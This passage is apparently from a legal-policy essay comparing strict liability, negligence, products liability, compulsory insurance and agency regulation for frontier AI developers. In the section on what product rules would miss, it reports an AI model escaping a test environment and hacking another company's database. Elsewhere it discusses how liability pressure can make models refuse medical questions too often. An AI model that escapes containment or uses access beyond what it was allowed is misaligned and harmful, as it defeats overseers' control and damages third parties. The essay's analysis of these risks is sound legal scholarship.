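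Neither can override the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in the illustration is 200 times the compensation. Weil's best precedent may be *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, which would exclude nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe.

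Weil also suggests paying part of each punitive award into an AI safety fund. That would avoid giving $1 billion to someone with a $5 million injury, but it would not by itself solve the constitutional problem.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil wants legislatures to require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced models. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could cause and set the amount of cover. The developer could then go ahead if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. Weil trusts this more than a licence that the government grants or refuses.

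Insurance also addresses a gap in his argument for liability. The prospect of damages will not deter executives who think a catastrophe is impossible, but an insurer that might have to pay will probably be more cautious. Henson proposes insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that pools insurance for nuclear plants. That law also caps what operators owe, and a similar cap would conflict with Weil's aim of making developers bear the whole risk.

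Insurance may not fit well with the rest of Weil's plan. California and New York do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so unless those states changed that rule, a policy there would not cover the part of the award that reflects catastrophic risk. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld warns that the cost of insurance could make strict liability harm the people it is meant to protect.

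### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability would discourage developers from offering useful things. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the model's developer would have to pay for the theft, a result he thinks virtually every court would reject.

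The problem extends beyond crime, because a developer collects only part of the benefit its model provides. Suppose users ask about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most benefit from a clear answer, but a few may use it to harm themselves. A developer that must pay for every such injury will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

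Weil would deal with this by subsidising AI development that benefits the public, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 2018 that combining strict liability with subsidies is better in principle than negligence for any activity that benefits outsiders.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also argues that a general subsidy, however large, would not solve the problem, because the developer would still save money each time the model refused a risky question. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and no legislature is likely to pass one.

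His reply is convincing for everyday questions but weaker against the punitive damages Weil proposes, which depend on catastrophic risk and would add little to the cost of answering a medical question.

Supporters of strict liability could limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that such capabilities are hard to define. A model that can attack a power grid on its own might qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. He thinks courts could draw the line only by weighing the danger of a release against the reasons for it, which is what negligence already requires. The same capabilities help defenders, so releasing a dangerous model may sometimes be justified. A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty with a cruder test, as California did when it set a computing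 threshold in SB 53, but that test would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives weak incentives when the potential harm exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful.

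This is a good argument against strict liability alone, but Weil designed his punitive damages for this situation. The expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, so a smaller accident would lead to a punitive award five times as large after the riskier release. Punitive damages lose this advantage if no smaller accident happens first, or if the award is too large to pay.

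When a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child's suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer the developer's carelessness from the behaviour itself. The developer could still try to prove it had been careful. In such cases his version of negligence would often lead to the same result as strict liability.

### Rhode Island's S0358

Rhode Island legislators considered strict liability for AI in 2025, but without the punitive damages or compulsory insurance that Weil proposes. Senator Victoria Gu introduced S0358 in February, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the House companion bill, H5224. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu described the bill as narrowly focused on accidental harm that the user never intended.

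The text of H5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some versions derived from them. A developer would have been strictly liable for an injury if three conditions were met:

- the victim was not a user of the model;
- the model did something that would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it;
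- neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that AI has no mental states. If a person who acted the same way would have had the relevant intention, the court would presume that the model had it too. But the developer would have a defence if the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The developer's own care would not matter.

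If a user had asked an AI agent to raise money for a charity and the agent had stolen from a stranger's bank account, the developer would have had to pay the stranger, however thoroughly it had tested the agent. The patient in the hospital example could not have used the law, because the criminal intended the attack. Sewell Setzer's family could not have used it either, because he was himself a user. These limits avoid most of Ramakrishnan's objection about misuse, but they also exclude many of the people now suing AI companies.

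The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed the House bill. On 18 March 2025, the Senate committee recommended holding S0358 for further study, and FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) records no vote on it. BillTrack50 (2025) lists it as dead on 20 June.

House members introduced a successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), in February 2026. Its definition of a developer has no computing threshold, so the bill could apply to much smaller companies. It was still in committee in April, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

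## Catherine Sharkey's products liability proposal and the case for putting agencies first

Weil values lawsuits mainly because they make developers pay for the risks they create. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) also values them for the information they give regulators. Her model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and many medical devices before they go on sale. Patients can often still sue over these products afterwards.

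### How lawsuits could inform regulators

A drug company must run three phases of clinical trials before the FDA will approve a drug, but some dangers appear only once a larger and more varied group of people takes it. A company that learns of such a danger can take the evidence to the FDA, which may require a new warning. If the company keeps quiet, injured patients can sue, and their lawyers can demand its records. The FDA can then revise its requirements, and courts can use them to judge later cases. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), which Sharkey (2024) quotes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the US Supreme Court said that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that state lawsuits uncover unknown hazards.

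Sharkey calls the present a "transition period" in which nobody knows enough to write good rules for AI. In the meantime, lawsuits would restrain developers and show regulators what goes wrong. She compares this to the early days of fracking, when the risks to groundwater and health were similarly uncertain. The comparison is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, because learning from harm after it happens is far less acceptable when the harm is a pandemic rather than a contaminated well.

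There is some evidence that lawsuits inform regulators. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 article by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private litigators play a direct investigative role in starting car recalls. But a federal safety regulator can require car recalls, and neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law sets up anything similar.

### One device through the loop

IDx-DR is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic device that the FDA allowed on the market.

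The FDA originally approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. In April 2023 it outlined a "predetermined change control plan" for software that does change. In the plan, the maker describes its intended modifications and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without applying again each time.

Suppose the maker of IDx-DR had such a plan, and an update made the software miss the disease in patients who also have cataracts. Sharkey's loop might then work as follows:

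1. A patient gets a false all-clear, goes without treatment and loses her sight. She sues, claiming that the updated design was defective and that the maker failed to warn clinics.
2. Her lawyers obtain the maker's test results, which show the missed cases.
3. The FDA learns of the results, requires a warning and tells makers to test future updates on patients with cataracts.
4. Another maker skips that test and a second patient is injured. Her lawyers cite the FDA's requirement as evidence of what the maker should have done.

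The loop stops working if the maker settles early and the test results stay confidential. It also depends on an agency with the staff and legal power to act on what it learns.

Insurers could contribute to the feedback loop, because they see claims from many companies and can advise each one on reducing its risk. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, already carries malpractice insurance and covers the liability of doctors who use the software. Sharkey finds it curious that the company chose malpractice insurance over products liability insurance, but sees the purchase as a sign that AI developers expect lawsuits.

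### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Whether it blocks a state claim over a medical device depends largely on how closely the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval, the FDA's most rigorous review, blocks most state product claims. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking the FDA's own requirements. A lighter review called 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA checks whether a device is substantially similar to one already on sale, does not block state claims. At the time of *Riegel*, full approval took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours and clearance took 20.

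The FDA authorised IDx-DR through a different route, which is for new devices of low to moderate risk and which *Riegel* did not address. Sharkey would have courts ask whether the FDA had already considered the risk the plaintiff complains of. If it had, the court should dismiss the lawsuit because it would reopen the agency's decision. If the plaintiff has evidence of a new risk, the case should go ahead. The patient with cataracts could therefore sue unless the FDA had considered that risk when it authorised the plan. Sharkey expects the FDA's fairly light review of learning software to leave ample room for such claims.

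Under *Riegel*, however, full approval can block a claim over a danger that nobody knew about when the FDA approved the device. The loop therefore works least well for the riskiest devices, where new information may matter most. Developers of general-purpose models cannot use this defence, because they do not need FDA approval to release a chatbot.

### Is AI a product, and does one rule fit all of it?

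Products liability applies to AI only if courts treat it as a product. The FDA regulates medical software as a device, but the Restatement defines products as tangible property. Sharkey would drop the tangibility requirement and allow claims over things that expose society to grave, widespread harm. This goes further than the *Garcia* ruling, which treated the app's design features as a product but not the ideas in it. Scale alone seems a poor test, since a careless accounting firm can harm thousands of people without selling a product.

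AI harms often involve a user or another company as well as the developer. Sharkey would ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. She cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a company that made bare-metal equipment had to warn about asbestos parts added later, because the equipment maker was often better placed to give the warning. The dissent applied the same theory and concluded that the maker of the asbestos parts was better placed. Sharkey's question is a sensible one, but courts may still disagree about how to answer it.

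In a 2025 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Ifeoma Ajunwa calls the proposal a useful temporary solution. She worries that plaintiffs will recover nothing for harms they cannot quantify, such as damage to their reputation, and that wealthy developers will "break things and pay damages later".

Sharkey has since moved away from a single rule. In *Untangling AI Liability* (forthcoming 2027), she and the tort scholar Kenneth Abraham argue that it will usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, treat it all as a service, or give it all immunity. According to the abstract, which LexBlog reproduces, they would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and rules created by legislatures, depending on the use and the type of harm. They also argue that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why an AI system did something, matters less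 than many scholars think. A court can ask whether a design was defective or a company's conduct unreasonable without reconstructing the system's reasoning.

Matching rules to uses is easier for a self-driving car than for a general-purpose model, which may both give medical advice and write code. Courts would have to decide which rule applies when one incident involves several uses. Abraham and Sharkey leave open whether tort law can apply such different rules to what looks like one subject.

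### What product rules would miss

Products liability covers harm from products that a business sells or otherwise distributes. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can cause serious harm without doing either:

- An employee steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill people.
- A developer uses an unreleased model internally, and it injures an outsider. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database.
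- A developer with no commercial motive publishes a model for anyone to download, and the model encourages a teenager to hurt himself.

Negligence can cover all of these. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), for example, the Florida Supreme Court recognised that anyone who holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

Courts could extend the product rules to free downloads, but those rules make everyone in the chain of distribution liable. A hobbyist who built a small app on a free model might then have to pay for harm caused by the model's defects.

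Ramakrishnan also thinks that product rules could confuse jurors. California's instruction on design defects asks them to weigh the cost of "an alternative design". But developers find most of a model's behaviour through automated training rather than designing it, and a plaintiff's real complaint may be that they tested too little. Sharkey answers that lawyers can cite a developer's choices about data and testing in a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but he expects the instruction to distort how jurors weigh those choices. He is open to using product rules alongside negligence, and Abraham and Sharkey would keep negligence for some harms, so the two sides are closer than they appear.

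### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that they would probably choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to choose one. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulators have real powers, and as a supplement after that.

Tort law does little about harms such as election interference, which rarely cause a provable injury to any one person. Case law can also take years to develop. The companies most eager to release a risky model may be those that most underestimate the danger, but a safety rule applies to them however small they think the risk is.

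Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even if regulation were strong, because regulators may fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence, and companies would find it harder to influence courts in many states than one agency.

Weil replied that tort law should be the centrepiece, because other ways of making developers pay for their risks would work less well. Governments can tax carbon emissions because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is roughly known, but nobody can measure the risk of an AI release that way. It should, however, be easier to trace an AI injury to a company than a flood to a particular power station.

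Weil also argues that regulators know less than the companies they regulate and must write rules before seeing what fails. Rules work well for established precautions but do little to make companies invent better ones. Under strict liability, a developer saves money whenever it finds a new way to prevent harm.

He concedes that tort law has gaps of its own. If a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and another developer then rushes out an unsafe product to stay ahead, no court would hold the first company liable. He accepts that some direct regulation may be needed for open releases and for protecting models against hackers working for foreign governments.

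Both sides therefore want some tort liability and some agency regulation. Weil agrees that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, so his case on catastrophic risks depends largely on his proposal for punitive damages. Until a legislature adopts that proposal and it survives a constitutional challenge, the agency-first side has the better argument on those risks. Weil's case is stronger for ordinary injuries that victims can trace and companies can afford to compensate.

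### Ramakrishnan's change of view

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in a Wall Street Journal article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026, he quotes that passage and writes that such capabilities "are now emerging". Among other evidence, he cites OpenAI's June 2026 report that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. He now considers regulation urgent. This is partly a return to his earlier position in the gap-filler article, which he co-wrote four months before the newspaper piece.

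His main argument for regulation expands on a concern from the gap-filler article, that liability discourages developers from looking for danger. If a developer tests for a risk and finds it, the test results are evidence that the developer knew about the risk, which could help a plaintiff prove causation or win punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals are also tempted to avoid testing, but regulators can require them to test and report.

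Strict liability would not solve this, because the plaintiff must still prove that the model caused the injury. The developer may have logs if a criminal used the model on its servers, but if he used a downloaded copy, the victim may never find out which model it was. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer could therefore reduce its exposure to liability by making the model downloadable, which is the riskier kind of release. Negligence law at least gives the developer a reason not to, since a jury might find that choice careless.

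Sharkey's claim that lawsuits produce information can be true even if the fear of lawsuits stops some companies from creating records, because lawsuits still bring out the records that exist. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. A legal duty to test and keep records would make that fear less of a deterrent to creating records, and lawsuits could still bring them out.

Bankruptcy is a further problem because a developer can't pay more than its assets allow. Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing a ruinous claim may take even bigger risks. If it is going to fail anyway, it loses little by rushing out a dangerous model that might earn enough to save it.

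Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate risks or hire independent auditors, or make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas deserve study but doubts they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give officials or independent firms the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

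### What happened with cyber insurance

Weil and Sharkey both expect insurers to help make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think the history of cyber insurance suggests otherwise.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) begins with a 2002 California law that made companies disclose breaches of personal data. Class actions followed, and companies bought insurance to pay for them. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance. It hoped insurers would find out which precautions worked and charge careful companies less.

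The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They usually assess security with a questionnaire, which can miss many weaknesses. For example, a company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even though some old accounts lack it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add that insurers avoid more intrusive checks for fear of losing customers to competitors. A company that improves its security may therefore see no change in its premium.

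Insurers also lacked data, because companies did not have to report most attacks. Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents until 2022. Insurers' own claims files were incomplete too, because lawyers overseeing the investigations sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case plaintiffs obtained it. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

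Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder because many incidents stay hidden, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may be frequent enough for insurers to model.

This is good evidence that insurers do not automatically make their customers safer. It is weaker evidence against liability itself, because a developer that pays part of its own losses still has a reason to prevent them. There are also only a few frontier developers, so an insurer could examine each one much more closely than it examines thousands of ordinary businesses. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties, and would start by requiring companies to report incidents, which would give both regulators and insurers better data.

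Insurers may not want the role. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on the Institute for Law & AI website describes several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk, though its author works for one of them. Developers would be unable to buy the insurance that Weil would make compulsory unless the market for it grew quickly.

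### Would anyone bar private lawsuits?

None of these agency-first scholars would abolish tort liability. Ramakrishnan wants to keep tort law as a backstop because regulators may lack expertise or become too close to the industry, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that liability is useful for some AI risks. The state laws that only an attorney general can enforce do not abolish negligence claims either.

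Jin Yoshikawa comes closer in a 2019 article, cited by Ramakrishnan, that proposed a social insurance scheme to replace most lawsuits over the AI injuries it covered. The scheme would compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault. It would therefore replace the courts' role in compensation, but it would not give an agency control over safety decisions.

### Two schemes that tie liability to oversight

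Matthew Scherer proposed a compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). A new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would ordinarily be strictly liable for any harm. Victims harmed by certified systems would have to prove negligence.

The threat of strict liability would be weakest for catastrophes, since a company that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to fear it. The agency would also need to know what makes a general-purpose model safe, which nobody has settled.

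In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies. Developers could choose to join one, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would receive protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. He would let the private bodies compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He also prefers overseeing companies to overseeing individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. The bodies might attract developers by being lenient. His plan includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on the government, whose expertise he doubts.

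In the hospital example, the patient would probably lose her claim against a certified developer, because a criminal customer carried out the attack. She could still sue the criminal if he were found and had money to pay damages. A family whose child died after a chatbot encouraged suicide could probably still sue the developer, because that complaint concerns the model's own behaviour.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection gives companies less reason to do more than the standard requires, and could lock in immature safety practices. It would also end many of the lawsuits that Sharkey relies on for information, so the private bodies would have to discover new kinds of misuse themselves.
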